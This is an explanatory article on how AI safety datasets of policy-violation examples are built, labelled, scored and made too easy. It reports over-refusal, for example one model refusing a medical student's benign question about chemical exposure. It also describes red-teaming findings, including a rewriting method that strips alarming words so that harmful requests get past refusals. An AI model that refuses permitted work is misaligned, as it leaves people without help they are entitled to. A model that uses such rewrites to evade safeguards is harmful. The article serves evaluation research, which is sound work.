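# Safety datasets of policy-violation examples: adequacy, difficulty and publication

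## What a safety dataset contains and how it becomes a score

Safety datasets are collections of short texts, mostly requests that someone might type to a chatbot, each labelled by whether it breaks a written rule. Companies that build AI systems use these datasets to teach a system what to refuse and then to measure how well it refuses. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found 144 open safety datasets for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its definition of safety was broad, covering social bias and moral judgement as well as dangerous requests. Of the 144 datasets, 102 came out in 2023 and 2024.

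The labels follow a content policy, a written statement of what a system must not produce or must flag. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, addressed to people who write such policies, recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and a few short examples close to the line. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually" because they make rules ambiguous. Topic alone does not determine whether content violates a policy. For example, the guide's sample policy for teenagers forbids encouraging the "Benadryl challenge", a viral dare to take too much of an allergy drug, but permits explaining why the dare is dangerous and telling someone who has taken too much to call poison control.

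Five public datasets come up again and again in research on this subject. All of them date from before 2025:

- OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, released: web text and machine-written passages with labels for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.
- AdvBench (2023): 520 harmful requests, which, as Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, point out, later dataset builders have often used as seed material.
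- ToxicChat (2023): 10,166 real messages to a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic, from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*.
- HarmBench (2024): 510 harmful tasks that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies.
- WildGuardTest (2024): 1,725 pairs of request and reply, with three human judgements on each, from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*.

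These datasets are old for the field but still in use. OpenAI tested new models on the 2022 set and on ToxicChat as late as October 2025.

### One request, from rule to label

Imagine a pharmacy chain with a chatbot on its website. One clause of its content policy reads: "The assistant must not help anyone take more of a medicine than its label allows. It may state the labelled dose, explain the danger of exceeding it, and say what to do after an overdose."

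Someone now has to find or write examples, and easy ones come quickly. "How many painkillers do I need to get high?" breaks the clause, and "What is the adult dose on the packet?" does not. A more careful writer adds an edge case, which is an example close to the policy's boundary, such as "The box says six tablets a day. My back is agony, so can I take nine if I spread them out?"

Three annotators read the request with the clause in front of them. Two mark it as a violation because the customer wants help to go beyond what the product label allows. The third marks it as allowed because the customer is asking a safety question and the truthful answer is no. The majority decides the label, so the request enters the dataset as a violation example, meaning a text labelled as breaking a stated policy.

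Real projects work in much the same way. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues took the majority of three independent judgements and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was higher on whether the reply was a refusal (0.72) than on whether the request (0.55) or the reply (0.50) was harmful.

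Those three judgements have to stay separate. A reply that says "no, six is the limit, please talk to a pharmacist" doesn't violate the policy, even though the request is labelled a violation. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a routine programming task, gives a harmless reply but fails its user.

The tablet question may also change the policy. Markov and colleagues describe regular calibration sessions at OpenAI, where staff reviewed ambiguous cases and disagreements between outside annotators and internal auditors, then rewrote the labelling instructions with more examples and sharper definitions. A similar session at the pharmacy might add a sentence saying that a customer who asks whether a higher dose is safe has not yet broken the rule. The same request would then need the opposite label.

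Finally, the dataset builder splits the examples into one portion for building the system and another for testing it. Lin and colleagues randomly divided ToxicChat in half. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of their tasks for tuning and 410 for the final test, and they forbid tuning on the test tasks or on anything with the same meaning. A good score on examples already used to build a system is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. This problem is called contamination.

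### Two kinds of system, two uses

The pharmacy could use its examples on either of two models: the chat model, which talks to customers and should decline to help with requests that violate the policy, or a guardrail model, a separate classifier that labels a request or a reply as allowed or not allowed. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains that products usually check both the user's message and the chat model's reply, though some check only one. The check on replies exists because an innocent-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer.

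OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends using the company's guardrail models to classify content against a policy, not to chat with end users.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a traditional guardrail classifier on thousands of labelled examples, and that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the rule from what the violating examples have in common. Such a classifier learns the pharmacy's clause only through the labels, so a skewed pattern in the labels produces a skewed rule. The newer kind of guardrail model takes the policy text as an input each time it classifies something, so the pharmacy could change the clause and enforce the new version the same day. Labelled examples are still useful, at least for now. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can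 still outperform the model that reads the policy.

Developers train chat models separately, on example conversations. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models directly on its safety policies.

Each kind of system can use a dataset for training or evaluation, but most published datasets are made for evaluation. Röttger and colleagues classed 112 of their 144 datasets as made for evaluation only. Just six consist of good exchanges between users and models, written for a model to learn from. Rao and colleagues are among the few who built both a training set, with 86,759 items, and a test set.

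### From labels to numbers

Suppose the pharmacy runs a guardrail model over 1,000 test requests, of which 70 violate the policy, roughly the proportion in ToxicChat. The counts below are invented.

| | Model flags it | Model lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Allowed by the policy | 25 | 905 | 930 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the model catches, here 50 out of 70, or 71%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 50 out of 75, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, calculated as twice their product divided by their sum, or 69%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 if either precision or recall is very low. Over-refusal means refusing or flagging something the policy allows, and its rate is 25 out of 930, or 2.7%. Some authors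 call this the false positive rate, and others report its complement, specificity (97.3%).

Suppose the tablet question is one of the 20 misses. If the calibration session had reversed its label, the same model output would count as a success.

Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that are right, is 95.5%. But a model that never flags anything would still score 93%, because violations are rare. Accuracy therefore mostly measures how often a model leaves harmless requests alone.

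Real results can be just as lopsided. When Lin and colleagues tested moderation tools available in 2023 on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation service reached a precision of 84.3% with a recall of 11.7%. Most of the messages it flagged were toxic, but it missed most of the toxic ones. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, had the opposite problem, with a recall of 77.3% and a precision of 6.3%. The F1 scores were 20.6% for OpenAI's service and 11.6% for HateBERT.

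F1 also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the proportion of violations in the dataset. If the pharmacy's model is tested, unchanged, on 500 violations and 500 allowed requests, it still catches 71% of violations and wrongly flags 2.7% of allowed requests. But because there are now far fewer allowed requests to flag by mistake, precision rises to 96% and F1 to 82%. The thirteen-point increase in F1 comes entirely from the mixture of examples, which is a good reason not to compare F1 across datasets without checking what share of each dataset is violations.

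For chat models the usual number is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\,y)$$

Here $y$ is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, $g$ is the method that writes the $N$ test requests $x_i$, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the chat model's reply, up to $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The function $c$ equals 1 if the reply carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If six of 200 replies carry out the behaviour, the attack success rate is 3%.

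The term $c$ is awkward because a person or program has to judge each reply, and the judge's mistakes directly affect the score. Earlier researchers often judged replies by searching them for fixed strings of text. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with this method, changing only the permitted length of the reply could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens for everyone.

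Developers often publish the rate of harmless responses instead of the rate of failures. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for the chat model Claude Opus 4.1, against 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The corresponding failure rates are 1.24% and 2.73%, so the newer model failed less than half as often. The difference is about 15 requests in every thousand, and how much it matters depends on what those requests were.

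A refusal score needs an over-refusal score beside it, since a chat model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. XSTest, a hand-built set from 2023, measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both the harmless response rate on harmful requests and the refusal rate on benign ones. Improving one of these rates tends to worsen the other. On cyber-related test cases in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

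### Where the examples come from

Real traffic contains phrasing that nobody would think to invent, but violations in it are rare. In a sample of prompts to OpenAI's systems, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04%, so 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would yield about four examples. To find violations faster, they labeled a mix of random prompts, prompts that the current classifier scored as likely violations, and prompts it was least certain about. The share of samples with any violation rose from 3.4% to about 40%. However, the violations a developer would most like to see are those the classifier confidently scores as safe, and these can enter the dataset only through the random portion.

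Traffic also reflects who was using the service when it was collected. ToxicChat holds two weeks of messages to one demo in spring 2023, and over 99% of it is in English. Companies rarely release their traffic. Markov and colleagues could not share their production test data for privacy and legal reasons, so the public 2022 set consists of web and machine-written text.

Human red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its failures, bring ingenuity that random sampling lacks. About half of the datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review are hand-written, but mostly by the researchers who published them; outsiders such as crowdworkers and competition entrants wrote a much smaller share. Red-teamers also tend to think only about how an attacker would use the system. Röttger and colleagues warn that a focus on jailbreaks (prompts engineered to get round a model's refusals) overlooks vulnerable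 people, like the customer with the bad back, who ask dangerous things with no ill intent.

Generating examples with a language model solves the problem of quantity. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, then prompted models with weak safety training to write texts that break each rule. They used a second round of prompting to turn these into safe counterparts on the same topic. The dataset has more than 100,000 examples, which are tied to written rules far more closely than those in most datasets. It is doubtful that generated text captures the messiness of real conversation, and Röttger and colleagues raise the same doubt about synthetic data in general. Machine labels also need checking. In an audit of 500 items, Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels for whether a request was harmful matched the human majority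 on 92% of items, compared with only 82% for replies.

The easiest source of examples is other people's datasets. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets in the review took some or all of their examples from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. HarmBench based its 200 standard tasks partly on AdvBench, and later datasets drew on both, so a flaw in AdvBench's 520 requests from 2023 can carry over into later datasets. Reused labels also follow another organization's policy, or an old version of one's own. When OpenAI returned to its 2022 dataset in 2025, it had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes made since.

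Much of the data developers test on is not public. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 leading model releases in July 2024 and found that 16 reported any safety scores, 11 of them using undisclosed data. A customer who is told that the pharmacy's chatbot is 98% safe would want to know whether the test examples were good enough to expose a bad chatbot, and she would need a way to tell without reading thousands of them. If the pharmacy keeps the examples private, should anyone outside it be able to check?

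## How much of a safety score comes from the dataset and how much from the model

Suppose the pharmacy's guardrail model labels 99% of easy examples correctly but only 40% of hard ones. On a test with nine easy examples for every hard one, its accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40%, or 93.1%. If the proportions are reversed, the same model scores 45.9%, and the whole 47-point fall comes from the choice of examples.

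A second model that gets 95% of the easy examples right and 60% of the hard ones would score 91.5% on the easy test, below the first model, and 63.5% on the hard test, above it. The second model ranks first once hard examples make up more than a sixth of the test. A dataset can therefore change which model ranks first. It can also raise or lower all the scores together, which does no harm as long as every model takes the same test.

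### Six models on three datasets

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models gives results for the same six models on two public datasets and a private one. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are guardrail models that read a policy. OpenAI made them by further training two of its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which serve as the baseline. The other two are Safety Reasoner, a guardrail model OpenAI uses internally, and gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model.

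| Model | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) | Internal set (multi-policy accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |

The best and worst models are 4.2 points apart on the 2022 set and 20.1 points apart on the internal set, where the average score is about half as high. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking trails gpt-oss-120b slightly on the 2022 set, 79.8% to 80.4%, but leads it by nearly 11 points on the internal set. The 0.6-point gap could easily be luck, so someone who had only the 2022 results would have thought the two models about equal.

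It is tempting to conclude that the public sets are easy and that the harder internal set brings out the real differences. That may be partly true, but the columns do not use the same scoring rule. For the internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every one of them. If a model is right with probability $p$ on each of $k$ policies, and its errors are independent, its multi-policy accuracy is

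$$A = p^{k}$$

If errors were independent, a model with 90% accuracy on each of seven policies would get all seven right 48% of the time, which is better than five of the six models scored. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were seven, Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would correspond to about 91% accuracy per policy and gpt-oss-20b's 32.1% to about 85%, so the 20-point range would shrink to six, close to the range on the public sets. With three policies, the figures would be 81% and 68%. Errors are probably not independent, and if they cluster on the same difficult texts, the true accuracy per policy is lower than these estimates.

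The all-or-nothing rule may therefore explain much of the drop and the wider range. Without the results for each policy, nobody outside the company can tell how much harder examples contributed. The models also had to apply different rules to the two datasets, with the company's internal safety policies used for the 2022 set and a short hand-written prompt for ToxicChat.

### The same measure on harder examples

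The same document contains a fairer comparison. OpenAI tested the four gpt-oss models as chat models, although it advises against using the two safeguard models that way. It used an older collection called the Standard set and a newer one called Production Benchmarks, which consists mostly of long, multi-turn conversations closer to what users send. Another model graded the replies, and the score is the share it did not find unsafe under the relevant policy.

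| Category and dataset | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit, Standard | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Non-violent illicit, Production | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| Violent illicit, Standard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Violent illicit, Production | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.657 |

On non-violent illicit requests, gpt-oss-120b went from 0% unsafe replies to about 31%. A test is saturated when most systems score near the maximum, so that it no longer distinguishes them. The rows for violent requests illustrate this even better, since all four models have perfect scores on the Standard set but differ by up to 16 points on Production Benchmarks.

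The two models' ranking on self-harm reverses between datasets. On the Standard set, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scores 1.000 and gpt-oss-120b scores 0.995. On Production Benchmarks, which split self-harm into two categories, the safeguard model scores about eight points lower in each. Training the model to classify text seems to have made it a somewhat worse chat model on self-harm, but the Standard scores don't show this decline.

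OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples for its newer Production Benchmarks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with OpenAI's flagship model that September, explains that these benchmarks concentrate on cases where existing models did not yet respond ideally. It warns that their error rates are therefore not estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

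Choosing examples in this way can also distort comparisons between models. An old and a new model might each fail on 5% of requests, but on unrelated ones. A test made up entirely of the old model's failures would then score the old model at 0% and the new one at about 95%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in a separate test of jailbreaks. Attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so lower refusal rates for the earlier models were to be expected.

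### Which developers still report the old refusal sets

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that recent models had saturated its Standard set and that it would soon stop publishing the results. The September 2026 card reports Production Benchmarks instead, because the Standard evaluations had become "relatively saturated". OpenAI has also retired two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) for the same reason. It advises against comparing the new scores with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and datasets have all changed.

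Anthropic has kept its single-turn refusal set, in which each test is one request and one reply. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% in its February 2026 system card, where Anthropic called these evaluations nearly saturated but still useful for catching a new model that had clearly become worse. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, five models scored between 96.34% and 97.46%. Between the two cards the test had grown from 15 topics to 16, and Anthropic mentions routine updates to its evaluations. No model appears in both tables, so the published figures are not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the test.

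On some parts of the set, models score too close to 100% for further improvement to be measured. On single-turn child-safety requests, four of the five models in the July card gave a harmless response every time, and the fifth did so 99.95% of the time. The models' responses were appropriate throughout in 86% to 89% of longer conversations on the same subject. The gap is wider for suicide and self-harm, where the five models score 98.8% to 99.7% on single requests and 54% to 69% on conversations.

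Part of that difference again comes from scoring. Anthropic passes a conversation only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. If each of ten replies had an independent 95% chance of being appropriate, only about 60% of conversations would pass. The margins of error on these conversation scores are 9 to 14 points, too wide to rank the five models with any confidence.

A safety score also depends on the product around the model. On the self-harm conversations, the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website raise Opus 5's score from 69% to 90% and Claude Fable 5's from 58% to 96%. Both gains are larger than the difference between any two of the five models without the instructions.

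The most recent results also vary. In an October 2026 summary of its newest models, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful single-turn requests about elections. As a coding agent, the same model refused only 84.3% of attempts at 61 cyber-related requests that broke the usage policy. As of late 2026, then, most single-turn refusal tests in familiar subjects are saturated, but tests in which a model holds a long conversation or takes actions are not.

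### Harder examples that changed the ranking

Anthropic also tried to make its saturated sets harder. For Opus 4.6, it generated 140,000 English prompts, half harmful and half benign, to use alongside a hand-written collection of 6,000. It rewrote the harmful prompts to make them more difficult and added elaborate justifications or an academic setting to the benign ones.

The harmful half was a disappointing test because no model's harmless response rate differed by more than 0.4 points from its English result on the old set. Examples meant to be hard may not be hard for a model, which is a reason to measure difficulty instead of assuming it.

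The benign half had a much larger effect. These are the rates of over-refusal in English:

| Model | Original benign set | Harder benign set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |

Sonnet 4.5 goes from joint best to worst, and Opus 4.6 from worst to best. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long, detailed justification as a sign of deceit, while Opus 4.6 looked at what the person was asking for. For example, when someone claiming to be a medical student described a hospital placement at length and then asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure, Sonnet 4.5 refused and Opus 4.6 answered.

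The rewritten prompts were harder for Sonnet 4.5 and, if anything, slightly easier for Opus 4.6, which no overall measure of difficulty would have predicted. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the dataset depends on which model is tested. For a pharmacy whose customers often explain their back pain at length, the interaction would matter more than the average score.

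### Nine guardrail models on public and new prompts

The largest reported fall is in Young's (2025) *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 requests, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new, and broke down accuracy for nine of the models.

| Guardrail model | Public requests | New requests |
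|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard-8B drops from first place to fifth, while LlamaGuard-3-1B climbs from sixth to first and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B from eighth to second. The rank correlation between the columns is only 0.10, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. Young concludes that good results on public benchmarks may be misleading and that contamination could be the reason, but acknowledges that the data cannot prove it. Public requests also tend to be more explicit, so surface cues (words that give the label away) could produce the same fall.

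A standard calculation, which Young does not make, divides the variation among these 18 scores between datasets and models. Write each score as

$$y_{md} = \mu + a_m + b_d + e_{md}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all 18 scores, $a_m$ is how far model $m$'s average lies above or below it, and $b_d$ is the same for dataset $d$. The remainder, $e_{md}$, is the interaction. For Qwen3Guard-8B on the public requests, the overall average is 52.7, the model adds 9.7 and the dataset adds 16.1, which predicts a score of 78.5. The actual score is 91.0, so the interaction is 12.5 points.

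Squaring each component and adding up over all 18 scores gives

$$\sum_{m,d}(y_{md}-\mu)^2 \;=\; 9\sum_d b_d^2 \;+\; 2\sum_m a_m^2 \;+\; \sum_{m,d} e_{md}^2$$

The dataset accounts for 4,688 (63%) of the total variation of 7,398, the model for 1,629 (22%) and the interaction between them for 1,081 (15%). On this evidence, knowing the dataset would be almost three times as informative about a score as knowing the model.

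### Why the 63% does not hold up

In Young's test, about 500 of the 1,300 public requests are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail model that allowed every request would score 38.5% on the public part and 6.9% on the new part, a fall of 32 points. The nine real models also fell by an average of 32 points.

Young reports each model's accuracy on benign requests over the whole test. If that accuracy is the same in both parts, subtracting the benign requests' contribution gives a rough estimate of accuracy on harmful requests alone. The 26-point fall for LlamaGuard-3-8B then shrinks to about three points, because that model missed most harmful requests in both parts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy still falls steeply, from about 91% to 30%, and WildGuard-7B's from about 84% to 38%. Splitting the variation again attributes 46% to the model, 33% to the dataset and 21% to their interaction,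 so the model now matters more than the dataset, reversing the earlier result.

Because 93% of the requests are labelled harmful, flagging too much barely lowers a model's score. This also casts doubt on Young's suggestion that the new top scorers, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, may be better choices where new kinds of attack are likely, since each wrongly flags about a third of benign requests.

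Some of those labels are questionable. Young gives "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" as an example of a boundary case, and the paper's counts imply that all ten boundary cases are labeled "refuse". Under most content policies, this question is a request for ordinary safety advice, so a guardrail model would be right to allow it. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89) but no written policy for them to apply, and annotators can agree on a label that a policy would reverse. On a set of 145, ten wrong labels can change a score by seven points. Young withheld most of the new prompts to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot count the doubtful labels.

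The sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and the five lowest scores on the new requests are within ten points of one another. The listed sources also add up to 1,545 requests, 100 more than the stated total, and the discrepancy is in the benign requests.

Scores also vary with the instructions that tell a guardrail model how to classify, which the split between dataset and model leaves out. Young reran five of the models with seven versions of these instructions. On identical requests, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one point. Some errors are formatting errors. Between 13% and 21% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's outputs in that experiment were not recognisable as a verdict.

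The study is still useful evidence that three strong performers on public data did much worse on unfamiliar requests, because their scores dropped by more than the mix or the margin of error could explain. But the exact size of those drops, and the 63% figure, deserve little trust.

### When the dataset matters more than the model

Applying the same split to the other comparisons gives very different answers.

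| Comparison | Dataset | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| The same six models, 2022 moderation set and internal set | 93% | 4% | 2% |
| Four gpt-oss models, non-violent illicit requests, Standard and Production | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Young's nine models, public and new requests | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Young's nine models, harmful requests only (estimate) | 33% | 46% | 21% |
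| Four Claude models, original and harder benign sets in English | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The top two rows involve the same six models. Replacing ToxicChat with the internal set raises the dataset's share from 26% to 93%, though that share includes the effect of the stricter scoring rule. No single percentage therefore applies in general. The dataset's share is high when someone compares similar models, such as the four gpt-oss models, on tests of very different difficulty. The model's share rises when the tests are similar in difficulty or the models are more varied.

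Training can make the model's share of the score very large. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a new guardrail model with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, which is the same size, on three datasets. The new model's F1 is 57 points higher on ATBench, which concerns AI agents, and 61 and 18 points higher on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which test policies absent from its training. The developers tested their own model, so the results call for some caution, but the dataset alone can hardly explain gaps that large on identical examples. The comparison also shows a clear interaction between model and dataset. AgentDoG-4B, a specialist model, does best on ATBench and less well on the policy datasets, while PolicyGuard-4B performs well on PolicyGuardBench and fails on ATBench.

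If one supplier advertises 98% on its own test and another 85% on a different one, the pharmacy should ignore the difference, which may reflect only the examples and the scoring rule. If it runs both products on the same examples, with the same policy and scoring, the test's general difficulty affects both and cancels out, but the interaction between test and product remains. A test full of short, blunt questions could still favour the product that does worse with customers who explain themselves, as the original benign set did when it put Sonnet 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.6.

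## What makes violation examples too easy: telltale words and near-duplicates

A test made of short, blunt questions can be easy because the wording reveals the answer. Suppose every violation in the pharmacy's dataset contains "overdose" or "get high", and no allowed request does. A program that searches for those terms would get a perfect score. But it would let through a customer who asks whether he can take nine tablets instead of six, and it would flag a mother who writes "My son has taken an overdose, what do I do?", a question the policy allows the chatbot to answer.

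Phrases like these are surface cues, and a guardrail model trained on such examples may learn little more than the list of phrases, since the list is enough to classify every training example correctly. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), if every training prompt containing words such as "malware", "suicide" and "firearm" is labelled "unsafe", the classifier catches most harmful requests but also flags requests from teachers, journalists and people looking for support. Cues can also be features other than words, such as the long justifications that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat as a sign of deceit.

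### How the cues get in

Language researchers found this problem before chatbots were common. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied datasets in which paid writers were given one sentence and wrote a second that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A classifier given only the second sentence could often predict the label, although the label was supposed to depend on how the two sentences related. One reason was that writers often used negation to create a contradiction.

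People who have to write hundreds of harmful requests have a reason to name the crime in each one: it is the quickest way to make the request unmistakably harmful, and annotators rarely dispute such requests. Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, leaving out common function words and verbs of instruction such as "write". Alarming expressions are heavily overrepresented, including "steal", as in "steal sensitive information", and "commit", as in "commit identity theft". Other cues consist entirely of ordinary words, such as "without getting caught".

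Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely incriminate themselves so openly. That is plausible for people trying to get round a refusal, but the study does not compare the two datasets with real malicious traffic, and some people do ask directly for what they want. Blunt requests fairly test whether a model refuses blunt requests, but they are weak evidence of how it handles subtler ones.

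Language models also leave cues in the examples they generate, and these are harder to guess. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, had Claude write more than half a million pairs, each a harmful request and a harmless twin that shared as many of its words as possible. They barred obvious crime words such as "hack" and "steal" from the harmful side. Every minute, a program also updated its count of the words that kept appearing on only one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other.

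Even with these precautions, pairs in which only the harmful request used "never" outnumbered pairs in which only the other request did by 13,896. "Own" was imbalanced in the other direction, by 14,815 pairs. A further round of edits cut these imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988, or between 1% and 1.5% of all pairs, which is probably too little for either word to help a classifier much. Few people would have suspected "own", so a dataset builder has to count words on both sides instead of relying on intuition.

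### What happens without the cues

If models refuse mainly because of alarming words, they should refuse less often when those words are gone. Golchin and Wetter found that after an automated rewrite removed such words, mean attack success across ten models rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench.

A rewritten request may lose its original harmful aim, and a chatbot that answers a harmless question hasn't failed. To account for this, Golchin and Wetter gave a judge model a description of the original request's harmful aim and had it rate each reply separately for how much harm it did towards that aim and how usable its details were in the real world. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was both harmful and usable, so a rewrite that had lost the original aim should have counted as a failed attack.

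Three human experts then rated 100 of the replies. The judge model matched the experts' majority on 90% of them for harm and 94% for usability. The experts agreed with one another less often, on 82% for harm and 77% for usability.

This is a reasonable check on the judge but a weaker one on the rewriting. Golchin and Wetter do not report having people compare the rewritten requests with the originals, and GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging. Still, a judge that is wrong about one reply in ten could not by itself produce a rise of 69 or 84 points, so the effect is almost certainly large.

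The cause of this result is less certain, because the rewrite changed more than the alarming words. The study has no control set of requests rewritten in the same way but with the alarming words left in, so it can't separate the effect of removing those words from the effect of the other changes. The ten models are also older than the leading models of autumn 2026. The result supports the narrower but still serious conclusion that a low attack success rate on AdvBench is poor evidence of how a model handles the same aims when they are worded differently.

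### Near-duplicates

Repeated phrases often come with repeated requests. Golchin and Wetter used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then scored the similarity of every pair of requests, with 1 as the maximum. A request counts as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request in the dataset is above a chosen threshold. For comparison, they took random samples from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The samples had to be the same size as the dataset because a larger collection contains more near-duplicates by chance.

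At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's requests have a near-duplicate, compared with about 6% of the maths problems. The AdvBench figure is over 70% at 0.9, over 45% at 0.95 and over 11% at 0.99, where two requests are almost exact copies. HarmBench has far fewer near-duplicates. At 0.85, 16% of its requests have one, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates at 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207, while all 200 of HarmBench's standard requests remained.

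The lower thresholds are debatable, since none is generally accepted and two requests that both begin "Write a tutorial on how to" can score as similar even if they concern different crimes. At 0.99, there is little doubt that two requests are near-duplicates.

Duplicates make a score less precise than the number of requests suggests. Take $n$ requests in groups of $m$ near-duplicates, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a model's results on two requests from the same group. It is 0 if one result tells nothing about the other and 1 if the model always treats the two alike. Each request then shares some of its luck with $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the average score by $1+(m-1)\rho$. Dividing $n$ by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated requests that would be equally informative:

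$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 520 requests in groups of five with a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 520 requests provide about as much information as 124 unrelated ones. If a model refuses 90% of them, the margin of error is 5.3 points, compared with 2.6 if all 520 were unrelated. If it refuses all of them, the data are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%, compared with about 0.6% for 520 unrelated requests.

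The group size of five is an assumption, but it is close to AdvBench's structure. If 70% of the 520 requests have a near-twin at 0.9, then 156 have none and the other 364 form 51 groups of about seven, so the average request belongs to a group of about five. The correlation of 0.8 is only a guess, but anyone who has a model's result on each request can calculate the real value.

Duplicates also give some requests more weight than others. Golchin and Wetter warn that this can inflate safety scores, which happens when models handle the repeated requests well. If a model fails on a request that has twenty copies, the duplication makes the model look less safe than it is.

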